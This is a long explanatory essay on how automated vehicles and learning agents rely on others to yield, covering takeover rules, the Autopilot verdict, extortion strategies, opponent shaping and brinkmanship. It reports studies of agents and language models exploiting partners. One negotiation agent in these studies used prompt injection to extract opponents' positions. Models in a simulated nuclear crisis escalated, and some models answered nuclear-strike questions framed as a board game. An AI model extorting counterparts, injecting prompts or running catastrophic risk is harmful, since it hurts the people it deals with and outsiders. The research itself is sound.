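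An automated vehicle may also rely on its own driver. Under Regulation 157, the system issues a transition demand, a request to take over, when it can't continue. Roadworks, bad weather or an approaching ambulance can trigger one. The system has to keep driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre at least 10 s after the demand, or sooner if there is a severe failure.

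At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 m in 10 s. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 people took to resume control in a driving simulator when nothing was urgent. Half took over within about 4.6 s if they had been watching the road, and within about 6.1 s if they had been reading. The slowest person took almost 26 s. Zhang and colleagues (2019) analyzed 129 studies and found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent, and more slowly when they are holding a phone or tablet.

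Drivers also need time to steer steadily again after they take the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that this took 35 to 40 s after a period of automation. A person who takes over after 6 s could therefore meet the time limit and still drive badly through the roadworks.

The test for reliance is what happens if the person does nothing. Under Regulation 157, the car should still come to a safe stop, so it relies on the person mainly to keep the journey going. However, if it stops in its lane, it relies on the drivers behind to avoid it. The regulation reduces this problem by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lane during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

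When nobody on board can drive, the vehicle may need remote help. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes a German law that requires a human supervisor, who can approve manoeuvres remotely or switch the vehicle off. San Francisco's power cut showed the weakness of such arrangements, when many Waymo cars sent requests for help at once.

### The Autopilot verdict

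Driver assistance systems rely on the driver all the time. European rules on EUR-Lex distinguish them from automated driving because they support drivers without replacing them. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and may have to act without warning.

In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car ran through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

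In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because his foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's speed control. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

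Tesla counted on McGee to watch the road, while McGee believed the car would brake for an obstacle. A manufacturer can foresee this misunderstanding, since people come to expect braking from a system that usually brakes for obstacles. The two people beside the parked vehicle had no part in this and no chance to react.

The verdict shows that a warning to stay attentive may not protect a manufacturer when a driver predictably ignores it, though it doesn't establish how courts should treat a car that issues a proper takeover request. The new UN rules address part of the problem of inattentive drivers. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a system that needs a person as a fallback must check that the person is ready before handing over, and bring the vehicle to a safe state if nobody responds.

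### Making other aircraft announce themselves

A safety rule can also require others to prepare long before they meet the machine. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, generally below 400 feet (about 120 m). Existing rules require small-drone operators to give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, drones would still give way to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically and to any aircraft taking off from or landing at an airport. They would have right of way over aircraft that don't broadcast in much of the remaining low airspace.

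Many gliders, balloons and older aeroplanes have no transmitter, and their pilots often don't legally need one. These pilots would have to avoid drones by sight, which is hardly realistic. At 500 m, a drone 1 m across looks as wide as a 1 mm pinhead held half a metre away, and a pilot flying at 50 m/s covers the 500 m in 10 s. Their practical option is to buy a transmitter, so they pay to avoid drones even if they never meet one.

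Putting transmitters on aircraft can be cheaper than making drones detect aircraft without them. If 1,000 drones share an area with 20 aircraft that have no transmitter, equipping the aircraft at $500 each costs $10,000, while fitting every drone with sensors that can detect a silent aircraft, at $2,000 each, costs $2 million. This doesn't show that the aircraft owners should pay, because the drone operators could buy the transmitters and still save almost all of the $2 million.

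The rule was still a proposal in January 2026, when the FAA reopened public comment on right of way and on the devices pilots could use to broadcast their position. Even if every pilot bought one, a glider pilot whose transmitter had a flat battery would lose right of way, possibly without knowing it, and a drone without its own sensors would fly on as if the glider weren't there.

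## Do learning agents exploit partners who adapt?

Safety rules set in advance what a vehicle may assume about other people. Software that learns from repeated encounters forms its own expectations, and the other side may be learning too. If one agent always looks for a better response to what its partner does, the partner can stick to a harsh policy until that agent learns to accept it. Like the merging driver, the partner relies on someone else to adapt, but by learning over many rounds rather than braking within seconds.

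### The bully strategy

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested a program they called Bully. Bully chooses its action as the leader in a leader-follower game would, then repeats it forever. In their version of chicken, the players earn these points, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player yields | Second player goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First player yields** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
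| **First player goes** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Bully always goes. Its partners used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In a simplified version that ignores future rounds, the estimate for the action just taken moves a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Suppose a learner is used to partners who yield, so it values going at 3.5 and yielding at 1.5. Against Bully, going causes a crash and gives a payoff of only 1. After 16 crashes, the estimate for going drops below 1.5 and the learner starts to yield.

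Bully earns 8 points fewer by crashing than it would by yielding, because it gets 1 point instead of 1.5 in each of the 16 rounds. But once the learner yields, Bully earns 3.5 points per round instead of 1.5, so it recovers the loss in four rounds.

In Littman and Stone's experiments, which ran for 30,000 rounds, Bully ended up averaging about 3.37 points out of a possible 3.5. The whole shortfall came from the learners trying a random action in one round out of ten, which meant they still went about once in 20 rounds. The learners earned just under 1.5. When two of the simplest learners played each other, they averaged about 2.5.

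A stubborn player can also help its partner. In another game, both players score highest if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone scores nothing. Two simple learners averaged only 1.4 out of 3 because they often got stuck defecting. Bully's best fixed action in this game is to cooperate, so the learner soon cooperated too and both scored close to 3.

Bully does badly against an equally stubborn partner, since two Bullies playing chicken crash in every round. It also gains little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where its best fixed action is to defect and the learner's best response is to defect too.

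Littman and Stone's other strategy, Godfather, cooperates as long as its partner does and punishes any refusal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner that remembered its own last move learned to cooperate with Godfather, which then averaged 2.95 points. Godfather averaged only 1.38 with a learner that had no such memory, because that learner couldn't connect the punishment with what it had done.

### How extortion works

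Bully gives its partner no reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that give the partner just enough reason to cooperate. In their main example, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0.

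Call the extortioner X and the partner Y. X looks only at the previous round.

| Previous round | Chance that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

These probabilities produce an extortion factor of 3, which means that X gains three times as much as Y compared with mutual defection. To find them, take X's payoff minus 1 for each outcome and subtract three times Y's payoff minus 1. This gives −4, −13, 7 and 0. Dividing by 26 gives −2/13, −1/2, 7/26 and 0. X then adds the result to 1 if it has just cooperated, or to 0 if it has just defected. (Any divisor of 13 or more would work. A larger one makes X change its behaviour more slowly.)

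Each of the four results is therefore the average change in X's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game, X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these changes must average out to zero. Hence

(s_X − 1) − 3(s_Y − 1) = 0,

where s_X and s_Y are the two players' average scores. This holds whatever Y does. Y can raise its own score only by raising X's by three times as much, and both scores are highest when Y always cooperates.

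| How often Y cooperates | How often X cooperates | Y's score | X's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 29% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 64% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Y can gain up to 2 points in a round by defecting, but X then becomes less likely to cooperate, so Y loses more than that in later rounds. Y's best reply is therefore to cooperate every time, even though X defects in more than a third of rounds. Y then gets much less than the 3 points per round it would get from mutual cooperation, but almost twice what it would get from mutual defection.

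X can't raise the factor indefinitely. With a factor of 10, X earns 4.13 and Y earns 1.31. As the factor grows, X's score approaches 4.33 and Y's approaches 1, so Y has less reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson simulated partners that made small changes to their strategy whenever this raised their own score. When player X used a strategy that fixed its gain over mutual defection at five times its partner's, every partner ended up giving X the maximum score of 3.94 and earning 1.59 itself. Press and Dyson also proved that a partner can't escape by remembering more of the game.

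Y's only defence is to refuse to cooperate and hope that X will offer better terms. This turns the game into an ultimatum, in which Y can accept a poor share or refuse and hurt both players. But refusing is pointless if X never changes its strategy, as in the case Press and Dyson describe, where X leaves the strategy running unattended.

### Do people give in to extortion?

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told they weren't playing a person. Two of the four programs were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning they were designed to encourage cooperation but not to earn more than their partner. The payoffs were the same as in Press and Dyson's example, and each point was worth 10 cents.

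The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicts. But people cooperated with them in only 34 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent with the generous programs. The more extortionate of the two, with a factor of 3, earned 19 cents a round, about half what it would have earned from someone who always cooperated. The generous programs earned about 24 cents.

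For every 10 percentage points less that someone cooperated with the more extortionate program, they lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people who faced extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those who faced generosity. More than half of all participants said that equality had affected their decisions, so many were probably punishing unfairness.

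They may also have had too little time to work out what paid best. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 256 students and two of the same programs. Half of the students played 60 rounds and half played 500. The researchers told half of each group that they were playing a computer.

The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when people played 500 rounds and knew they were playing a computer. Under those conditions, it averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program averaged 2.26. People cooperated with the extortionate program in 56 per cent of the first 100 rounds and 76 per cent of the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, it averaged 3.13 points a round, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation. The two programs earned about the same when people knew they were playing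 a computer but played only 60 rounds, and the generous program earned more at both lengths when people didn't know.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. People also have less reason to punish a machine that won't change. Either way, telling people they are dealing with a program, which is usually good practice, may make them easier to exploit.

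Extortion between people has mixed results. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that people who played like extortioners earned more than their partners but less than generous players, unless they won a €10 bonus. Their partners kept giving up earnings to punish them, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down.

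Extortion pays better when one side has more power. In an experiment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of 29 players in a stronger position behaved like extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents on average, while the other 16 earned 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other players' partners.

### Training an agent to shape its partner

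Littman and Stone chose a strategy by hand, and Press and Dyson derived theirs mathematically. In opponent shaping, an agent learns for itself how to influence what its partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a well-known method for this called LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine how each agent behaves, and V₁ and V₂ the total rewards they can expect. A naive learner treats its partner as fixed and changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁ fastest. A LOLA agent predicts its partner's next learning step and tries to raise the reward it will get after that step. Its own step is

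δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ and η set how far the LOLA agent and its partner move in each step. The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for the effect of small changes in θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is the naive learner's step. LOLA adds the second, which multiplies two effects: how much the agent would gain if its partner behaved differently, and how far the agent can alter the direction in which its partner learns.

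For example, suppose a partner cooperates with probability y, which costs the partner 1 point and gives the agent 3. The agent rewards cooperation with probability x, which costs the agent 2 points and gives the partner 3. The expected rewards are then

V₁ = (3 − 2x)y and V₂ = (3x − 1)y.

If x and y are both 1/2, the naive term is −1 because giving a reward leaves the agent worse off, so a naive learner gives fewer rewards. Once x falls below 1/3, the partner no longer gains by cooperating and learns to stop. LOLA adds a term of 6η. If η is 0.25, that term is 1.5 and the total is +0.5, so the LOLA agent gives more rewards.

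The agent still has no reason to reward its partner more often than cooperation requires. Rewarding it slightly more than a third of the time is enough, which earns the agent about 2.3 points a round and leaves the partner with almost nothing. An agent that accounts for its partner's learning can therefore sustain cooperation while keeping most of the benefit.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3.

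| Pairing | Average score per round |
|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.99 each |
| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.28 for LOLA, −1.54 for the naive learner |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 each |

LOLA took the larger share when it played a naive learner, but the naive learner also did better than it would have with another naive learner. Two LOLA agents playing each other did better still. They usually learned tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. When a more elaborate agent that expected its partner to use LOLA played a LOLA agent, both did slightly worse.

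In these tests, the LOLA agents could read the exact numbers that determined their partner's behaviour, which a real competitor would be unlikely to reveal. LOLA agents also played a game in which agents cooperate by collecting coins of their own colour. Those with full access to their partner's numbers did so about 80 per cent of the time, while those that had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour did so about 60 per cent of the time.

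### From extortion to cooperation

A LOLA agent assumes its partner is a naive learner, which is false when the partner is also a LOLA agent. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces some of LOLA's failures to agents that push ahead to force compliance, counting on the opponent to respond. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant". The model cars that collided when both planned as leaders made a similar mistake.

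*LOQA* (2024) summarises some later attempts to correct this. Stable opponent shaping blends LOLA with a method that converges more reliably. COLA addresses the inconsistency that arises when two agents each assume the other is naive.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to see the partner's policy or know the partner's learning rule. The agent plays many games with a partner that updates its policy after each batch. The agent sees the history of all these games and updates its own policy only at the end. Because an action in one game can affect the partner's next update, and through it all later games, the method credits the action with its share of those later results.

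Meulemans and colleagues also explained why agents like this end up cooperating. An agent profits most from a naive learner by extorting it. But when two agents that have learned extortion meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both learn to do so.

This can happen only if the agents keep learning. Two copies of Press and Dyson's fixed extortioner would get stuck defecting, because neither ever cooperates after a round in which both defected.

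Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues got the same result from fairly ordinary training in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Their agents played half of their games with another learning agent and half with randomly generated fixed strategies. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out and adapt during a game of 100 rounds. They learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed-strategy partners, or told the agents whom they were playing, the agents learned to defect.

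Weis and colleagues then tested the explanation one step at a time. They took an agent that had learned to adapt during a game, stopped its training, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative. The agents' ability to adapt first made them exploitable, then helped them to cooperate. But they tested this only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. And an agent whose training has stopped can be extorted without reaching the later stage, in which further training makes both agents more cooperative.

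### Language models that shape each other

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did similar experiments with language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They first used reinforcement learning to train pairs of small models (Gemma 2 2B), with each model learning as if the other's behavior were fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models learned to defect, as simpler learners usually do.

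The researchers then turned one model in each pair into a shaper. Its partner updated after every game of 20 rounds, but the shaper updated only after every five games, so it could learn how its behaviour in one game changed its partner in the next. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes. In the stag hunt in the table, both players do best by cooperating, but cooperating is risky if the other player doesn't.

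| Game | Two naive models | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The result in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worse for the partner than extortion. A partner that replies as well as possible to an extortioner earns at least as much as it would from mutual defection, but the shaper's partner earned 0.10 when it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper took advantage of its partner's poor learning: it cooperated often at first, then less and less, while the partner went on cooperating.

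In chicken, the shaper didn't change the models' total payoff. Without a shaper, one model learned to go and the other to yield, and which one yielded varied from run to run. With a shaper, the partner yielded in every run. In the stag hunt, both models earned about three times as much with a shaper as without one.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. Its partner kept the usual rewards but learned to cooperate, and scored 2.86. So whether shaping helps or harms the partner depends partly on what the developer rewards.

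### Mistakes that look like exploitation

An agent can also force people to give way without gaining anything from it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Both earn 20 points for each soup, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

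The researchers trained some agents with copies of themselves and others with a model that imitated human players. The agents trained with copies did very well with copies but much worse with the human model. In a kitchen with a ring-shaped path, they usually expected everyone to go round in one direction. People had no such preference, so the agents often bumped into them and kept doing so "until the human gives way".

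The agent has learned a convention that its copies share and people don't. Its behavior looks like Bully playing chicken, but it loses points while it blocks the way. In another kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves used only the top pot. They waited for the person to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one. Driving networks that learn among copies of themselves can have the same problem when they meet other software or people.

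Mistakes of this kind matter less in competitive games. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an agent expects 3 points because it assumes its opponent will play perfectly, but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points because it counts on its partner to choose well, but gets 1 when the partner doesn't.

In a test with 60 people, agents trained with the human model scored higher in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best other agents in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the agents' habits and kept out of their way. A team's score can therefore leave out some of the work the person does to adapt.

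Developers have since made such agents better partners, mainly by training them with a wider variety of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on a range of conventions scored higher on average than people did with an expert human partner, and the evidence for this difference was fairly weak. *CooT* (2025) describes agents that learn to coordinate with a new partner during play.

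Training an agent with varied partners helps only if the partners' preferences include those that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who prefers to make tomato soup. An agent trained with varied partners ignored that preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless. All of its training partners had been trying to score as many points as possible.

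A better model of people should reduce mistakes like these, because the agent does best when it fits in with its partner. But the same model could make exploitation worse when an agent gains from others yielding, because the agent can use it to find out how much they will put up with.

### What carries over to real systems?

These games have two players, a few possible moves and rewards that the researchers chose. The players meet repeatedly, whereas a driver may never meet the same car twice. But a fleet meets a city's drivers every day, and those drivers can learn what to expect from it.

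An automated car may also meet another company's fleet. Foerster and colleagues give the example of automated cars whose developers collect data from a fleet and periodically use it to train new software. Suppose one company's cars take very short gaps, and a second company retrains its software every month on what its cars encounter. The second company's cars might learn to leave more room for the first company's. The first company wouldn't need to use a shaping method or even know this was happening, because a stubborn policy can be enough, as Bully shows.

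This wouldn't work on a road exactly as it does in chicken, because the learner in the first example crashed 16 times before it gave way, and no company would accept that. But software that loses points for hard braking or delay can learn to yield without any crashes. The second company's passengers would then have longer journeys, which crash statistics wouldn't show.

Language models are harder to judge. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper worked by changing what its partner learned in training, so it could exploit a deployed model this way only if the developer kept training that model on its interactions. A model that has finished training can still adapt within a conversation, as Weis and colleagues' agents did within a game, but those agents were small networks trained for one game.

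Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model and let it answer with only one symbol per round. They don't know whether larger models would be easier or harder to exploit. A model that can talk could object to an unfair offer or ask a person for help, but its partner could also use language to mislead it.

Developers can test for this weakness before they release an agent by copying Weis and colleagues' method, which is to freeze the agent, train a second one to earn as much as possible from it, and measure how much the first one loses. An agent that fails this test shouldn't negotiate for anyone, and passing doesn't rule out failure against a cleverer opponent.

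## What happens when AI systems bargain by raising the risk of disaster?

Littman and Stone's Bully got its way by crashing repeatedly until its partner learned to yield. A negotiator with only one chance can't teach the other side this way, but it can use brinkmanship, raising a shared risk of disaster until the other side prefers to give in. Brinkmanship is a form of reliance on the other side, because both suffer if neither concedes in time.

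### Threats that leave something to chance

Negotiators can commit themselves too, like the driver who throws away the steering wheel. For example, a house buyer could sign a contract to forfeit £50,000 if they pay more than £300,000. A seller who knows this and has no other offer must choose between £300,000 and no sale. Schelling (1980) studied commitments like this, and the threats they make believable, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960.

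Someone who makes a threat says they will do something that they would rather not do when the time comes, such as burning goods they could still sell. A warning describes what they would do anyway, such as selling the goods to another customer. People readily believe a warning once they know the facts, but a threat is credible only if whoever makes it is committed to carrying it out.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a later book, Schelling compares Churchill's statement that the British would fight on the beaches with Britain's decision to go to war over Germany's attack on Poland. Nobody supposed Churchill had spent the night calculating whether fighting on the beaches was worth it. The decision over Poland was different, because many territories aren't worth a war and a threat to fight for them can sound like a bluff.

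Some disasters are so bad that hardly anyone would believe a threat to cause one on purpose. Schelling's answer is a threat that leaves something to chance. The negotiator takes a step that might lead to disaster, such as moving troops to a border, and neither side fully controls what happens next. The other side only has to believe that the negotiator will keep risking war, not that they would choose it. The vehicle in Soni and Fox's experiment used the same principle by keeping a small chance of not stopping for pedestrians.

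Seeming irrational can also help a bargainer. In one of Schelling's examples, a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

### How much risk is worth running?

Suppose a negotiator gets 100 if the other side gives in, 70 by conceding, and 0 if the talks break down. If p is the chance that holding firm leads to a breakdown, holding firm is worth 100(1 − p) on average. That is at least 70 as long as p is no higher than 30 per cent. In general, the highest tolerable risk is

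(W − C)/(W − B),

where W is the value of winning, C of conceding and B of a breakdown.

Now suppose both sides face these figures, and each thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the other will hold firm. Each expects 80 from holding firm and 70 from conceding, so both hold firm and both get 0. Each calculated correctly but underestimated how much risk the other would tolerate.

Risk can also build up in steps that each look acceptable. Suppose every day of a stand-off carries a 10 per cent chance of a breakdown. Holding out for one more day is worthwhile if the other side is then at least 26 per cent likely to give in. If both sides keep believing the other is that likely to give in, and so hold out for a week, the total chance of a breakdown reaches 52 per cent, a risk neither would have accepted at the start.

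These calculations assume that negotiators bear the results themselves. A software agent bargains with the money of its principal, the party it acts for, and pursues the score its developer has set. If the developer scores a breakdown as 60 instead of 0, the agent will run far more risk than its principal would. A breakdown may also hurt people outside the talks, and the table adds a case in which they lose 200.

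| Whose results count | Value of a breakdown | Highest tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's | 0 | 30% |
| The agent's own score | 60 | 75% |
| The principal's and outsiders' | −200 | 10% |

An agent that ignores the outsiders therefore accepts three times as much risk as one that counts their loss. If a developer measures only the average value of completed deals, breakdowns don't affect the score, so there is no limit on the risk the agent will accept.

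### Tough and friendly negotiators

The worst outcome in most tests of AI negotiators is a failed deal, but these tests show how often pressure works. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all using the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair sale, a tenancy and a job, and could walk away from any negotiation.

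The researchers had another model rate the warmth and dominance of each set of instructions. Warm agents reached more deals. They also earned more overall in the tenancy and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue for another. But among completed deals, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more.

This makes it easy to choose the wrong agent. Suppose a cold agent earns 80 points per deal but closes only 60 per cent of its negotiations, while a warm one earns 65 and closes 80 per cent. The cold agent earns more per completed deal, but it averages 48 points per negotiation and the warm one averages 52.

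The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their positions. It then didn't have to guess how far they would go, and it pressed them whenever their offers fell short of those positions. Its opponents rated it among the worst 4 per cent of agents to deal with. The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation and reached a deal 81 per cent of the time, one of the highest rates in the competition.

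Vaccaro and colleagues didn't measure whether agents expected their opponents to concede. Agents may also have been right to let some talks fail, since walking away from an overpriced chair does no harm. The results are better evidence about bargaining style than about how a model behaves when failure would be a disaster.

### Language models in chicken and ultimatum games

Chicken comes closer to brinkmanship, because choosing to go is safe only if the other player yields. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten freely downloadable models play a single round of it, repeated 300 times for each pairing. One model, Granite 4.1 8B, chose to go in 96 per cent of rounds, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family never did.

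The two models that always yielded scored highest, with about 87 points out of 100. The one that nearly always went scored lowest, with about 70, although two others did almost as badly. If 0 stands for a crash and 100 for going while the other yields, as is usual in chicken, about three in ten of its attempts to go must have ended in a crash. A player who can get 87 by yielding should go only if the risk of a crash is no more than 13 per cent. The test recorded the models' choices but not what they expected their opponents to do, so this model may have misjudged its opponents or not considered them at all.

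Other tests look more reassuring. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In one of them, the Nash demand game, each player names a share of a prize, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. When models played one another, their typical demands were between 32 and 51 per cent, so most pairs would have been compatible. Models that cooperated readily in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't demand less than the others, so a developer can't use cooperation in one game to predict how hard a model will bargain in another.

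In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports ten rounds of this game between 300 pairs of language-model agents. The average offer fell by about a third, from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. Responders rejected 19 per cent of offers in round 7 but only about 2 per cent by the end, when proposers could count on almost everyone to accept the lower offers.

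According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that language models reject low offers, as people do, unless told to act as purely rational maximisers. A user who tells an agent to get as much money as possible could make it easier to exploit, because an opponent who knows about the instruction can offer almost nothing.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

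Payne also built in the element of chance that Schelling described. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. The side that took the action knew this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the more severe action. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games.

Nuclear pressure usually failed. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that used tactical weapons or went further. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

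The models' predictions show how they relied on one another's restraint. By the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude was close to winning. GPT-5.2 had earlier failed to carry out a nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve, so it predicted that GPT-5.2 would do nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a full strategic strike and won. Gemini used unpredictability much like the man with bloodshot eyes, and called its reputation for this "a tool, not just a trait".

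GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without one, mostly by holding back while they escalated, but won six out of eight with one. Twice it chose a severe nuclear option short of all-out war, and an accident turned that into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

The simulation's rules encouraged some of this. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn, so a model could win a nuclear war. In the scenarios, some leaders were also told that their opportunity might not come again. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often any model would behave this way, and newer models have replaced all three.

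Playing a game may also remove some of a model's usual restraint. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that several models refuse to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but will consider the same decision as a move in a board game. Simulations can still reveal weaknesses that developers should look for. For example, GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline would have dangerously misled anyone trying to predict how it acted when there was one.

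### Why agents might race to commit

GPT-5.2's opponents escalated partly because they had learned that it would hold back. If agents that adapt to others get worse deals, each agent has a reason to stop adapting and make a binding demand before anyone else does. Kokotajlo (2019) named this danger in *The "Commitment Races" problem*.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs dividing a resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60 per cent, but needs time to check whether the other has done the same. If both commit before either has checked, their demands total 120 per cent and neither successor can back down.

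The tolerable-risk formula shows why agents might risk a clash. Suppose an agent expects the other to demand 60, so it will get 40 if it waits. If it commits first, it gets 60 and the other must settle for 40, but if both have committed, both get nothing. Committing is then worthwhile as long as the chance of a clash is below (60 − 40)/(60 − 0), or one in three. Agents that can make commitments faster than others can check them are more likely to clash.

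The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that agents that can read each other's code can verify promises to cooperate. But being able to read the code also makes aggressive commitments more believable, and therefore more attractive.

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that consider only the consequences of their present options, even if someone created the situation maliciously. Such an agent gives in to anyone who commits first. An agent that refuses unfair demands on principle gives others less reason to make them, as does a responder who rejects low offers in the ultimatum game. But if the other side has already made an irreversible commitment, refusing brings about the disaster.

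A compulsory waiting period might also help. Agents would announce their commitments and see everyone else's before deciding whether to make their own binding. They might still race to announce first, so the rules would have to ensure that doing so brought no advantage.

It is unclear whether very capable AI systems would avoid this problem by themselves. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay about superintelligent AI, originally argued that they could. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now suggests only that its solution might stop slightly incompatible demands from leading to disaster.

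### Making a clash harmless

Two sides can sometimes remove the disaster without agreeing on who should give way. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that leave neither side worse off, no matter how their representatives would have bargained.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain. By default, both countries send armies, and they go to war if both representatives demand the desert. The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The table gives the actual results, with Aliceland's first.

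| What the representatives do | With armies | Without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland's demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia's demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

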